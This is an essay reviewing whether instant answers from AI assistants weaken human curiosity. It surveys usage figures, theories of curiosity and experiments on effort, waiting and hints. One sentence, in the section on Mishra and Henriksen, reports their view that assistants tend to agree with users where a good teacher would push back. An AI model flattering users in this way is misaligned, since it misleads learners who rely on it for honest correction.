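# Does instant AI answering weaken human curiosity and the motivation to inquire?

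## The question and the four things it could mean

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are conversational systems that answer questions directly. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to write replies by training on enormous amounts of text. Instant answering means that a person can ask a question in ordinary words and get a complete answer within seconds, with almost no effort. Psychologists, educators and people in the search business disagree about how living with instant answers affects curiosity. Some expect people to lose the inclination to find things out for themselves, while others expect them to ask more questions than before.

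The habit is already common. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, about half used chatbots, about a quarter used them every day, and about four in ten used them to search for information (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*). ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion active users by November 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. The 20% figure comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and did not explain how it compared the two search volumes.

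### The worry and the hope

The psychologist Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic states the worry most broadly. In *How AI inhibits our curiosity, and what to do to regain it* (2026), he writes that when answers arrive ready-made and sound confident, "the motivation to explore diminishes."

Anne-Laure Le Cunff, a researcher at King's College London who used to work at Google, fears something narrower. In The Straits Times' *Why AI summaries pose a danger to learning* (2026), she argues that curiosity needs time between asking and finding out, because people waiting to know one thing also take in whatever else they come across. A three-second answer ends the wait before they have come across anything. She predicts that "questions will become endpoints" and that over time people will get better at extracting conclusions than at making their own connections, though she doesn't expect them to stop asking.

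In *The Curiosity Paradox*, Mishra and Henriksen (2025) worry about which kind of curiosity people practise. They distinguish discovery curiosity, the pleasure of exploring, from deprivation curiosity, the discomfort of missing a fact, which ends when the fact is found. AI assistants are very good at relieving that discomfort. Each quick answer rewards the wish for closure, so the learner may slowly come to associate learning with getting rid of questions. Mishra and Henriksen call this the "deprivation curiosity trap". They think assistants make it worse by tending to agree with users when a good teacher would push back. They present the loop as a possibility and report no test of it.

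These are different predictions. Someone could fit Le Cunff's prediction by asking forty questions a day and following up none of them, yet still feel as curious as before.

The case that instant answers lead people to ask more comes mostly from companies that sell answers. Elizabeth Reid, who runs Google Search, made it in an April 2026 interview described in PPC Land's *Google's Liz Reid on who will own search*. She argued that people weigh whether a question is worth the trouble and usually let it go, but that they ask more of these questions when answers take less effort. Kopytoff (2024), in *Google’s search chief makes a case for optimism*, had already quoted her making the same point about the "billions of questions that people don't even ask". Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, goes further in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Aravind Srinivas*.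 He says that "the journey begins after you get an answer", and Perplexity accordingly lists related questions under each reply.

Google's *AI in Search*, a company post from May 2025, reports that AI summaries increased use of Google by over 10% in its biggest markets for the types of query that trigger them. This is some evidence that people are asking more, but weak evidence that they are more curious. The number of queries rises equally whether someone asks a follow-up question out of interest or rewords a question that got a bad answer. A higher number also wouldn't refute Le Cunff, because people might well ask more questions and explore each one less.

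### What an assistant changes

Suppose someone wonders why the sky is dark at night. The quick reply is that the Sun is on the other side of the Earth, but that does not explain why starlight leaves the sky dark. In an infinite, unchanging universe evenly filled with stars, every line of sight would eventually end on a star, and the whole night sky would be as bright as the surface of the Sun. Astronomers call this Olbers' paradox. Most of the solution is that the universe has a finite age, so light from the more distant stars has not had time to arrive. The expansion of the universe has also stretched very old light until the eye can no longer see it.

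| | Library | Search page | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | An hour, or until Saturday | Seconds for the links, minutes to read them | Seconds |
| Effort | Travel, catalogue, index, reading | Choosing keywords, opening and judging pages | Typing the question as it came to mind |
| Who finds the sources | The reader, perhaps with a librarian | Software ranks them, the reader picks | The assistant |
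| Who combines them | The reader | The reader | The assistant |
| What turns up by chance | Neighbouring books, other chapters | Side links, pages on a slightly different question | Whatever the answer mentions or suggests |

A library reader who wants to know why the night sky is dark may find nothing under "night" in an astronomy index, because the discussion is under "Olbers". A children's encyclopedia gives the Sun as the reason and a cosmology textbook gives the age of the universe, and the reader has to work out that both are right about different things. Along the way they may learn that Edgar Allan Poe guessed at the modern answer in 1848. Someone using a search engine can still notice the conflict between the two explanations, but only if they open more than one link. An assistant will probably give both explanations in one paragraph, so the reader gets the better answer sooner but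 doesn't see that the two had to be reconciled.

Some of the effort that disappears was never worth much, such as the work of reducing a question to keywords. Reid's example, as PPC Land reports it, is a diner who needs a cheap table for five, with children and one vegan, and who used to type "restaurants in New York" because a search engine could not handle the rest. Reconciling two explanations is more valuable work, but an assistant does both for the user. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, which means using a tool or another person to reduce the mental work a task demands. A library reader also relies on the cataloguer and the textbook's author, but an assistant takes over much more of the work.

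People using an assistant can also still come across things they weren't looking for. An answer about the dark sky might well mention the faint microwave glow left over from the Big Bang, which Le Cunff gives as an example of a discovery by two physicists who kept asking about a hiss in their antenna. But the reader sees it because the software included it, in an answer that already feels finished.

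Two things complicate the comparison. The middle column applies to fewer searches now that Google places an AI summary above many of its links, and six in ten US adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they read such summaries. Also, hardly anyone went to a library to answer a question about the night sky. Without an assistant, people often wouldn't ask an idle question like this one at all, which is the strongest point on Reid's side.

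### The terms

State curiosity is the momentary wish to know something specific. Trait curiosity is a person's lasting tendency to become curious and to act on it. In *Curiosity across the adult lifespan*, Whatley, Murayama and colleagues (2025) measured both in 1,218 US adults. For state curiosity, they showed each person 63 trivia questions, such as what manufacturers add to white sugar to make it brown, and asked how curious the person was about each answer, from 1 to 10. For trait curiosity, they used ten statements like "I enjoy exploring new ideas". The two scores were only weakly correlated, and older people described themselves as less curious in general but were more curious about the trivia. Evidence that one kind of curiosity has changed therefore doesn't show that the other has.

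State curiosity usually starts with an information gap, the difference a person notices between what they know and what they want to know. Because the person has to notice the difference, someone satisfied with "the Sun is on the other side" has no gap about the night sky, however little they know.

Information seeking is what people do to get an answer, as distinct from how much they want it. One can change without the other. *More time and effort, same curiosity* reports three experiments with 419 participants in which making information harder or easier to get did not change how curious people were about it. The difficulty probably does affect whether people look for the information.

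Intrinsic motivation means doing something because it is interesting or satisfying in itself. In *Curiosity and Metacognition*, Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) describe one account of curiosity as intrinsic motivation to explore and learn. A student who looks up Olbers' paradox for tomorrow's exam is seeking information for an outside reward, though they point out that real studying often mixes the two motives. Persistence is continuing to work on a problem when one could skip it or stop. People can persist without curiosity, for example out of pride or for pay.

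### Four claims that people run together

"AI makes us less curious" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

Weakened curiosity can mean that people feel less curious, which is a claim about state curiosity. To support it, a researcher would need to show that people who have been using an assistant rate their curiosity about new questions, such as whether the universe has an edge, lower than comparable people who have not. Both groups would have to give their ratings before seeing any answers. A drop in curiosity about a question the assistant has just answered would not support the claim, because answers are supposed to satisfy curiosity.

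It can mean that people act less on the curiosity they have. The natural test is a free-choice measure, which records how long people continue an activity when nothing requires them to. For example, a researcher could leave someone alone with astronomy books, or with the assistant itself, and see whether they keep exploring after they get an answer. Counting clicks is a poor substitute, because a person who opens one page where they used to open five may have lost interest or may have found what they wanted on the first.

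It can mean that people give up sooner when no assistant is there. To check this, researchers can use a withdrawal test, in which they remove the assistant and see whether its former users stop trying earlier than people who never had it. Getting more answers wrong is not enough, since someone can try hard and fail. Even if former users do give up sooner, the cause may have little to do with curiosity. Someone who loses a calculator after using it for an hour may skip the long division, but that wouldn't show that they had lost interest in numbers.

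Or it can mean that people's lasting disposition changes, so that years of instant answers make them less inquiring. This claim would matter most, and it is the hardest to show. Researchers would need to measure the same people over months or years, when they aren't using the assistant, and record what they do as well as what they say about themselves. They would also need a comparison group, because people's curiosity may drift with age whatever they use. If the difference disappeared after a few weeks without the assistant, it would be better described as a habit than a disposition.

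### Experiments, correlations and effect sizes

A randomised experiment assigns the AI assistant by chance, so if the two groups end up further apart than chance would plausibly explain, the assistant is the likely cause. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports one such experiment with 354 people solving fraction problems. Some had an assistant for the first twelve problems and then lost it without warning, while the rest worked alone throughout. On the last three problems, the group that had lost its assistant skipped 20% of the time, against 11% for the others.

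The effect size (d) is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. Here the difference is nine percentage points and the standard deviation is about 33, so d is 0.27. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small. In a repeat with 667 people, which corrected a flaw in how Liu and colleagues had screened participants, the averages were 10% and 7%, giving a d of 0.10, too small to distinguish from chance.

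A correlation measures how closely two things go together, from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1. The correlation between state and trait curiosity in Whatley and colleagues' sample was 0.23, so either one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. A correlation also doesn't show what causes what, and neither does a comparison between groups that people sorted themselves into. In the repeat experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers later skipped 13% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints skipped 5%. Asking for answers may have sapped their persistence, or the people least inclined to try may have been the ones who asked for answers. The groups had looked alike on a pretest, which makes the second explanation less likely, but the pretest had only three easy problems and can't reveal much. Liu and colleagues call these findings "not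 necessarily causal".

This problem is worse in surveys of everyday use. According to Pew Research Center, two-thirds of US adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Trait curiosity is also lower among older adults. A survey that compared users with non-users could therefore find that users are more curious even if chatbots had weakened their curiosity.

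## What theories of curiosity predict when answers are cheap

A theory of curiosity explains what makes a person want to know something, and therefore what an AI assistant would have to change to weaken that desire. The four theories most relevant to instant answering all imply that a satisfactory answer ends curiosity about that question, but they differ about what happens to curiosity about the next one. Most of the researchers who developed these theories weren't thinking about AI assistants, so predictions about assistants usually have to be derived from them.

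### The information gap

Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, described curiosity as a kind of deprivation that arises from an information gap. He wanted to explain why curiosity is intense but passes quickly, why it goes with impulsiveness, and why satisfying it tends to be disappointing.

Golman and Loewenstein (2014), in *Curiosity, Information Gaps, and the Utility of Knowledge*, later turned the idea into mathematics. In their model a person may be unaware of a question, aware of it without knowing the answer, or sure of the answer. Only someone who is aware and uncertain has an information gap. How curious they are depends on how uncertain they are and how much attention they are paying. Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious U*, a review that compares the formulas of seven theories, write this as

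curiosity ∝ w × H

where ∝ means "is proportional to", w is attention and H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. For a question with two possible answers, one of which the person believes with probability p,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Uncertainty, H, is measured in bits. Suppose someone thinks Mercury and Venus are equally likely to be the hottest planet. Then p is 0.5 and H is 1 bit. Someone who is 90% sure that it is Mercury has only 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so with equal attention they should be about half as curious. The answer is Venus, but their mistake doesn't affect the prediction because the formula depends only on how uncertain people feel.

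Golman and Loewenstein expect curiosity to be stronger when a question matters more, when something draws attention to it, or when one answer would settle several questions. In their example, a student waiting for a test score grows more curious once the test is over, more curious still once the teacher has marked it, and most curious when the teacher is standing there with the marked papers. An AI assistant puts nearly every answer within similar reach, so it might make idle questions harder to ignore. Curiosity also passes quickly, so an assistant can answer a question that would have faded before anyone reached a library.

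The formula has no term for the time or effort it takes to get an answer. Making answers quicker and easier to get should therefore leave people's initial curiosity unchanged and affect only how often they act on it. This agrees with the experiments in *More time and effort, same curiosity*.

What happens after the answer is less certain. The answer "Venus" reduces the entropy to zero, but it can also make the person aware of a question they had never considered, such as why Venus is hotter than Mercury despite being almost twice as far from the Sun. If the assistant immediately adds that a thick carbon dioxide atmosphere traps the heat, this second gap opens and closes within a single paragraph.

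Golman and Loewenstein would not count that as a loss. They describe a birdwatcher who learns the name of a songbird she had never noticed. Her curiosity lasts barely a moment, yet they argue that she is better off than if she had never known the bird existed. They rely on introspection because, as they acknowledge, researchers can't easily offer people a choice about whether to become aware of a question. Even if she is better off, she may not go on to ask about other birds.

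On this theory, an answer could do harm if it makes people feel they know more than they do. Desvaux and colleagues argue that confident replies from AI assistants foster an "illusion of competence", and that a learner who wrongly believes a topic is settled has much less reason to start a new inquiry. In the formula, H has fallen further than the person's knowledge justifies.

### Why curiosity often peaks at middling confidence

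In a 2009 experiment that Frede, Bardach and colleagues (2026) describe in *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity*, Kang and colleagues gave people 40 trivia questions, such as which instrument was invented to sound like a human singing (the violin). They asked how confident each person was of the answer and how curious. Curiosity was highest at moderate confidence and lower at both ends, and several other research groups have since found the same pattern. Uncertainty alone doesn't explain it, because people are most uncertain when they know nothing about the answer. Someone with no idea which of the eight planets is hottest has 3 bits of uncertainty, three times as much as someone torn between two.

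The information-gap explanation is that as knowledge grows, attention to the question rises while uncertainty falls. In an invented example, the person who knows nothing about planets gives the question an attention weight of 0.2, and the other two give it 1. Multiplying attention by uncertainty gives a curiosity of 0.6 for the novice (0.2 × 3 bits), 1 for the person torn between two planets and 0.47 for the one who is nearly sure.

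Dubey and Griffiths, in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, get a similar hump by working out how someone with limited time ought to spend it. They define the value of a person's knowledge as

V = Σ pᵢcᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of meeting question i in the future and cᵢ is the person's confidence that they could deal with it. A sensible learner spends the next minute wherever it will raise V most. Dubey and Griffiths assume that the first minutes spent on a question raise confidence a lot and later ones less and less. If every question is equally likely to come up, the learner should go for whatever they know least about. But if the things people have met often are also the things they are likely to meet again, the gain from a little more study is proportional to −(1 − c) log (1 − c). That is zero at no confidence and at full confidence, and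 it peaks at about 63%.

People seem to adjust in roughly this way. Frede and colleagues summarise experiments in which curiosity peaked at moderate confidence when familiar things were more likely to come up again. When confidence was unrelated to what would come up again, people were more curious the less they knew. Curiosity therefore doesn't always peak at moderate confidence, and Ten and colleagues warn against expecting it to.

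This account also gives the most pessimistic prediction about AI assistants. The c in the formula is confidence in being able to respond, and someone who always has an assistant available may feel able to respond to almost anything. If they already feel 99% sure of coping with any question, studying it can raise their confidence by at most one percentage point, so they have little reason to be curious about anything. This prediction holds only if people treat the assistant's knowledge as part of their own competence, and it wouldn't apply to someone who simply enjoys understanding things.

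Frede and colleagues tested how people respond when shown a gap in their knowledge. They gave 501 people a quiz on elephant conservation in Botswana and then let them read or skip six chapters, each of which answered three of the quiz questions. Before each chapter, half the participants saw a bar showing how much of its content they already knew (0%, 33%, 67% or 100%). In a second experiment, all 511 participants also knew that another quiz was coming. The main analyses left out people who read all six chapters or none.

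When people had answered one of a chapter's three questions correctly, seeing the bar tripled the odds that they would read the chapter (the number of times people read for each time they skipped). In the second experiment, it raised the odds about eightfold. A bar at 100% cut the odds by more than three-quarters in both experiments. People who saw no bar were about as likely to read a chapter they knew well as one they didn't, so people apparently didn't act on gaps in their knowledge unless they were shown them.

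The first experiment didn't show the expected peak in the middle. Participants who saw the bar were about as likely to read at 0% as at 33%, and less likely at 67%. Few chapters fell into the 0% group, though, so this is only weak evidence against a peak. Reading a chapter is also a form of information seeking that needn't come from curiosity, and in the second experiment people may have read to do well on the quiz. Still, an AI reply that seems to cover everything may affect the reader like a bar at 100%, while one that mentions what remains unexplained may work more like a bar at 33%.

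### Learning progress

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, a computer scientist, and Jacqueline Gottlieb, a neuroscientist, are among the researchers who think that people are curious about whatever they are currently getting better at. The idea began as a practical way to make robots learn on their own. A robot that keeps track of its prediction errors can spend its time on activities where the errors are shrinking, and move on when they stop. Ten and colleagues write the human version as

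curiosity ∝ LP

where LP, learning progress, is the rate at which someone's competence at a task is changing.

This also produces a hump when learning starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. On the simplest such curve, progress is proportional to b(1 − b), where b is competence on a scale from 0 to 1. The product is 0.25 at 50% competence and 0.09 at either 10% or 90%.

A learner attracted only by uncertainty would behave differently from one attracted by progress in what researchers call the noisy TV problem, where a screen turns black or white at random. Uncertainty about the next colour stays at 1 bit however long they watch, so the first learner would never leave, while the second would soon leave because their predictions never improve. Some evidence suggests that people follow progress. In an experiment that Desvaux and colleagues cite, people choosing between tasks used information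 about their own competence to avoid the easy ones, and models that included learning progress fitted their choices best.

The effect of instant answers on curiosity therefore depends on whether they make the user better at the subject. Someone who asks why Venus is hot and understands the reply can now predict that its night side is hot too. They have made progress in seconds that might have taken half an hour with a textbook, and since curiosity follows the rate of progress, they should want to continue. Someone who pastes in a list of quiz questions and copies out the replies gets no better at predicting anything about planets, so the theory gives no reason to expect them to stay interested. An assistant could also take a person through an easy subject so fast that they stop improving within an afternoon and lose interest, but that would be fine if they moved on to something harder.

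People have to judge their own progress, and a fluent explanation may make them overestimate it. The two theories make different predictions about the effect of this mistake, which an experiment could test. On the information-gap account, someone who wrongly feels that they understand Venus should lose interest at once. On the learning-progress account, the feeling of getting better keeps people curious, so a false sense of progress should hold their interest until they think they have nothing left to learn.

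### The region of proximal learning

The psychologist Janet Metcalfe holds that people are most curious when they feel they almost have the answer. She and her colleagues call this being in the region of proximal learning. They didn't state the theory as an equation, but Ten and colleagues express it as

curiosity ∝ (1 − AR) × g(F)

F is how strongly the person feels that they know the answer, and g is a function that rises more and more steeply. AR is 1 if they can retrieve the answer from memory and 0 if they can't. So curiosity rises faster and faster as the person feels closer to the answer, then drops to zero when they retrieve it. The extreme case is having a word on the tip of the tongue. A person in that state may not be torn between rival answers, so such conflict can't be the only source of curiosity.

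On this theory, the form of the reply matters a great deal. A complete answer sets AR to 1, so if the person was close to finding it themselves, it ends their curiosity when it is strongest. A hint raises F but leaves AR at 0, so it should make them more curious. Metcalfe has tested this prediction in experiments. For the same reason, Desvaux and colleagues favour assistants that give hints and follow-up questions before answers, though they say the evidence on how language models affect curiosity in education "remains thin".

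A complete answer can still make people curious about related questions by making them feel close to knowing those answers too. Somebody who has just learned why Venus is hot may feel that they almost know whether the same thing is happening on Earth. This depends on remembering the explanation. If they forget it because they can always ask again, they will feel no closer to answering related questions than before.

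The theory also helps with Mishra and Henriksen's worry that assistants train people in the wrong kind of curiosity. In a study described by Ten and colleagues, Litman and colleagues measured people's lasting tendencies toward curiosity as interest, which resembles Mishra and Henriksen's discovery curiosity, and curiosity as deprivation. People who scored high on deprivation were more curious about answers on the tip of their tongue, while people who scored high on interest were more curious about questions they had no answer to. So the danger may depend partly on what people ask. Asking an assistant for the name of a half-remembered film mostly exercises deprivation curiosity, however quickly it replies, while asking about an unfamiliar science exercises interest curiosity.

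### The reward-learning cycle

Kou Murayama and his colleagues treat knowledge as a reward, like food or money. *An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity* (Erdemli, Audrin and Sander, 2025) describes the steps. A person notices a gap in their knowledge, looks for the answer and finds it. If the answer is satisfying, they become more likely to look for answers again. If it falls short of what they expected, they may become less likely to. The answer also adds to their knowledge, which helps them think of more questions and starts the cycle again.

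More than the other three, this theory offers a prediction about lasting change. Ten and colleagues explain that a person's tendency to feel interest builds up gradually from how rewarding their past attempts to find things out have been. An AI assistant lets people ask and get answers many more times a day with less effort, so if the answers are satisfying, heavy users should become more inclined to ask. But Loewenstein thought that satisfying curiosity tends to disappoint. Golman and Loewenstein explain that people pay less attention to a question once they know the answer, as when someone is desperate to hear a piece of gossip and then forgets it. A user who is disappointed thousands of times may learn to expect less from answers and stop asking.

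It also matters which action gets the reward. If asking an AI assistant always brings a satisfying answer, the habit of asking it grows stronger. A person with this habit could be as curious as ever and still do very little when the assistant is unavailable, because they have had no practice at other ways of finding out.

Erdemli and colleagues object to any theory that starts from gaps in knowledge. The world is full of gaps, and if noticing one were enough to make people curious, "encyclopedias would be addictive." They find no explicit mechanism in Murayama's framework for why some gaps make people curious and others don't. They propose that people quickly judge whether a gap is relevant to them, whether it is new or unexpected, and whether they could cope with the answer. A relevant gap that seems too much to handle produces anxiety, and the person avoids it. Assistants could well change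 people's judgement of whether they could cope, but they can't so easily make a subject relevant. For example, a question about quantum mechanics looks less hopeless to someone who can ask for a simpler explanation as many times as they like, even if the subject is no more relevant to them than before.

### A worked example: chains of questions

All four theories allow answers to lead to new questions, but their formulas do little to predict how often this happens. Ten and colleagues note that theories like Dubey and Griffiths's, which treat curiosity as the best use of limited time, assume that the learner chooses from a fixed list of known tasks. The effect of AI assistants on curiosity may depend on whether that list grows. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates why.

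Suppose ten questions occur to someone in a week, with answers worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 points to them. They pursue every question whose answer is worth at least the effort of getting it. If slow search takes 6 points of effort per question, they pursue five questions. If an assistant takes 1 point, they pursue all ten. This illustrates Elizabeth Reid's argument that people ask more when asking is easier.

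Now let each answer prompt k further questions, on average, that the person also pursues. One starting question leads to k more, those lead to k² more, and so on. As long as k is below 1, the whole chain contains

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

questions. If k is 0.6 with slow search, each chain has 2.5 questions and the week's total is 12.5. With instant answering the total is 10/(1 − k), using whatever k is for instant answers. If k is still 0.6, the total doubles to 25. If no answer leads anywhere, k is 0 and the total drops to 10. The two methods break even at k = 0.2, so instant answering produces more inquiry only if its k stays above that.

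Reid and Le Cunff could therefore both be right. At k = 0.3, each answer prompts half as many new questions as before, but the person pursues 14.3 questions, 14% more than before.

The break-even point also depends on what the assistant replaces. If the person already had a fast search engine that took 2 points of effort per question, they were pursuing nine of the ten questions, or 22.5 including follow-ups. An assistant can add only one starting question, so k would have to stay above about 0.56 for the total to rise. An assistant that replaces a library can discourage many follow-up questions and still raise the total, but one that replaces a search engine can discourage very few.

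A fall in k, the average number of follow-ups per question, might also have nothing to do with the person's curiosity. Suppose that the five most valuable questions keep their k of 0.6, and that the five questions the assistant adds are trivial and lead to no follow-ups. The valuable questions and their follow-ups total 12.5, and the added questions bring the total to 17.5, of which 7.5 are follow-ups. The overall k has fallen from 0.6 to 0.43, although the person still pursues everything they used to, and just as far. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that they had become less curious.

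People sometimes avoid answers that are easy to get, so the calculation is too simple in treating effort and expense as the only things that hold them back. Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021), in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, separate curiosity from the wish to savour good news and ignore bad news. Few people at risk of Huntington's disease take the genetic test for it, although it costs little, and Golman and Loewenstein suggest that people don't want to think about a bad result. Not every extra question comes from curiosity, either. Seiler and Dan (2024), in *Boredom and curiosity*, compare boredom to hunger, because it drives people away from a dull situation, and curiosity to appetite, because it draws them towards something in particular. Someone who questions an assistant in a waiting room may mainly want to stop being bored.

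The four theories give different reasons why k might rise or fall, but they leave out whether people feel that the inquiry is their own. That feeling is central to self-determination theory, a theory of intrinsic motivation.

| Theory | What instant answering should do | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Information gap | Leave initial curiosity unchanged. Afterwards, raise interest in the topic if the answer reveals a new gap, and lower it if the answer seems complete | People are no more curious about a topic after an answer that reveals a gap than after one that seems complete |
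| Learning progress | Sustain curiosity about subjects in which users feel they are improving, and weaken it where they feel no progress | Curiosity does not follow people's sense of their own progress, once uncertainty is equal |
| Region of proximal learning | End curiosity about a question when the full answer arrives, but raise it when a hint brings the answer closer | Hints that bring people closer to an answer leave them no more curious than before |
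| Reward-learning cycle | Make people more inclined to ask over months if answers satisfy them, and less inclined if answers disappoint | How satisfying past answers were makes no difference to how much people later ask |

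## Experiments on waiting, effort and being told the answer

Before AI assistants were common, psychologists had begun to vary how hard people had to work for an answer, how long they had to wait for it and whether they could be sure of getting it. Most of these experiments use trivia questions and take an hour or less. They mainly test whether these conditions change how curious people feel and how often they act on their curiosity, though a few also measure how soon people give up.

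### Harder answers, equal curiosity

Emily Liquin, a psychologist at the University of New Hampshire, ran the three experiments in *More time and effort, same curiosity*. In the first, 82 students saw 40 trivia questions, each with the number of times they would have to press the K key to see the answer. The number was either 15, which took about 3.4 seconds, or 60, which took about 11.5 seconds. The students rated their curiosity from 1 to 7 before they started pressing. The average was 3.53 for answers that required 15 presses and 3.56 for those that required 60.

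Liquin reports a Bayes factor of 133 in favour of no effect, meaning that a model in which effort made no difference predicted the ratings 133 times as well as one in which it did. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because she used her software's default settings, which treat differences of several standard deviations as plausible. A small real effect would therefore also have produced a Bayes factor favouring no effect. The confidence interval, from −0.08 to 0.04 standard deviations, is a better guide. If eight extra seconds of key pressing affect curiosity at all, the effect is probably less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

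In the second experiment, 174 adults recruited online uncovered a five-letter answer one letter at a time, at 3 or 12 presses per letter. They gave their ratings after the first letter, so that they had felt the effort before rating anything. Half of them then had to uncover the rest, while the others could skip to the next question. In the third experiment, 163 students had nine seconds to solve a word search puzzle and saw the answer only if they succeeded. They knew in advance whether over 70% or fewer than 30% of earlier participants had solved the puzzle. Again, only half could skip.

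| Experiment | Price of an answer | Average curiosity, low and high effort | Answers people chose to pursue, low and high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 or 60 key presses | 3.53 and 3.56 | No choice |
| 2 | 15 or 60 key presses, letter by letter | 4.36 and 4.20 without a choice, 3.49 and 3.43 with one | 49% and 41% |
| 3 | Easy or hard puzzle | 4.18 and 4.17 without a choice, 4.08 and 3.95 with one | 91% and 80% |

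The one exception was in the second experiment, where people who couldn't skip were slightly more curious about the answers that took little effort, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. It disappeared when Liquin left out questions whose answers people were already sure they knew. She suggests that people whose guess fits the first letter want to see it confirmed, especially if that takes little work. She doubts that this happens much outside the laboratory.

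People were more likely to pursue answers that were easier to get. In the second experiment, when Liquin compared questions that people were equally curious about, the odds that they would pursue the answer were 2.45 times as high if it was easier to get. In the third, the odds were 3.94 times as high for the easy puzzles as for the hard ones, though people may have skipped the hard ones partly because they expected to fail. People also pursued more answers when they were more curious. In the second experiment, they pursued 5% of the answers they had rated 1 for curiosity and 83% of those they had rated 7.

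So how much people look for answers can differ from how curious they feel. Liquin points out that many earlier researchers had measured curiosity by information seeking. That measure would have suggested here that making answers harder to get makes people less curious. With AI assistants, it could wrongly suggest that people have become more curious, if easier access to answers only leads them to ask more.

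The result is also evidence against a simple version of the idea that answers are rewards. People usually value a reward less if they have to work or wait for it, so answers that required more work or waiting should have aroused less curiosity. Liquin tentatively suggests that curiosity depends on what people would learn if they got the answer, and that they ignore the work or wait needed to get it.

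She mainly cautions that the effort in her experiments had nothing to do with learning. Pressing a key 60 times teaches people nothing about planets, but someone who reads a chapter to find the hottest planet also learns other things. She would expect effort to affect curiosity when it is a sign that a subject is difficult and progress will be slow. Her findings therefore apply best to the drudgery that assistants remove, such as the trip to the library, and only weakly to reconciling two explanations of why the night sky is dark. People may also be poor judges of their own curiosity, so their ratings could miss a real change.

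### What people will pay for an answer

Curious people are willing to wait for an answer they can't get any other way. Marvin and Shohamy (2016), in *Curiosity and Reward*, analysed the choices of 81 people who saw 69 trivia questions, such as which poisonous snake smells like freshly cut cucumbers. For each question they could say that they knew the answer, skip it, or look at a blank screen for 10 to 30 seconds and then see the answer. The session lasted an hour whatever they chose. They were more likely to wait when they were more curious and when the delay was shorter.

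One weakness is that people rated their curiosity after the whole task, when they had seen the answers they had waited for. A good answer may have made them remember being more curious than they were. Kang, Hsu and colleagues avoided this problem in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning* by collecting the ratings first. They told 20 students that each answer would appear after 5 to 25 seconds and that they could give up at any point. The students waited 3.7 seconds longer for each standard deviation increase in their curiosity. Another ten students had 25 tokens to spend on 50 answers, and tended to spend them on the questions they were most curious about. Liquin reports that Hsee and Ruan, and later Lau and colleagues, found that curious people will even expose themselves to electric shocks for information.

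Marvin and Shohamy conclude that information works as a reward, much like money or food. To measure how much better or worse an answer was than expected, they took each person's satisfaction with it, rated from 1 to 7, and subtracted their curiosity about the question. A satisfaction rating of 6 and a curiosity rating of 4 gave a score of +2. About a week later, people were more likely to remember the answers with higher scores. Murayama's reward-learning cycle also predicts that satisfied people will ask more questions, but the study could not test this because the experimenters supplied all the questions.

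In *Impatience for information*, Molnar and Golman (2024) found that people were less willing to obtain information if it would come later, even when the delay didn't make it any less useful. Their two experiments used real work and real money and included 2,406 people, far more than any of the other studies of waiting. Participants were more impatient for information than for cash, and they were impatient regardless of how they expected the information to make them feel. Molnar and Golman take this as evidence that curiosity is a drive that passes quickly.

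That conclusion goes a little beyond the result, because they measured what people were willing to do. Liquin cites a study by Noordewier and van Dijk that found no evidence that the length of a delay changes how curious people say they are. But people who expected a long wait felt more discomfort and more annoyance at not knowing, while those who expected to find out soon were in a better mood. Delay thus resembles effort in that it makes people seek less information without making them say they are less curious.

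Dan, Leshkowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Urges now, interests later*, propose that curiosity combines an urge that rises and fades fast with an interest that stays fairly constant. This might explain why curiosity can seem both fleeting and stable. If they are right, a delay mainly removes questions driven by an urge, and many of the extra questions people ask AI assistants may be of this kind.

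### Curious people who put off the answer

On the reward view, the more curious people are, the sooner they should take an answer that is available at any moment. Janet Metcalfe, who developed the theory of the region of proximal learning, suspected that more curious people would take it later, because they want to find the answer themselves. She thought that curious participants in Marvin and Shohamy's experiment had waited for the answer because they had no other way to learn it.

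Metcalfe, Kennedy-Pyers and Vuorre (2021), in *Curiosity and the desire for agency*, changed that experiment so that nobody had to wait. Columbia University students read general knowledge questions with one-word answers, such as the surname of the male star of *Casablanca*, and said how curious they were. Two buttons then appeared. One revealed the whole answer, and the other revealed its next letter as a hint. Students could take as many hints as they liked.

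In all three experiments, students took longer to ask for the full answer when they were curious. In the second, they waited 4.2 seconds when they were curious and 3.1 when they weren't. They also took more hints when curious, 3.3 on average against 2.0. Some incurious students might have known the answer already, so in the third experiment Metcalfe and colleagues removed every question that people said they could answer, and the pattern remained.

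The samples were small, with 26 students in the first experiment and, after exclusions, 22 in each of the other two. Each student answered up to 128 questions, which makes the comparison between a person's curious and incurious moments more reliable than the sample size suggests, but doesn't make these Columbia students representative of other people. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the first experiment, going from no curiosity to the maximum added about one second, but the data are compatible with anything from a tenth of a second to two seconds. The best reason to believe the result is that it appeared in all three experiments.

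The waiting times are hard to interpret because students had to press the same button to see the answer and to move on. Bored students may have pressed it quickly to get to the next question, which would make curious students look slow by comparison. The waiting time also included any time spent on hints, so the two findings overlap. The hints are better evidence, because a student who only wanted to know the star of *Casablanca* had no reason to uncover "B" and then "O" when one click would have shown "Bogart".

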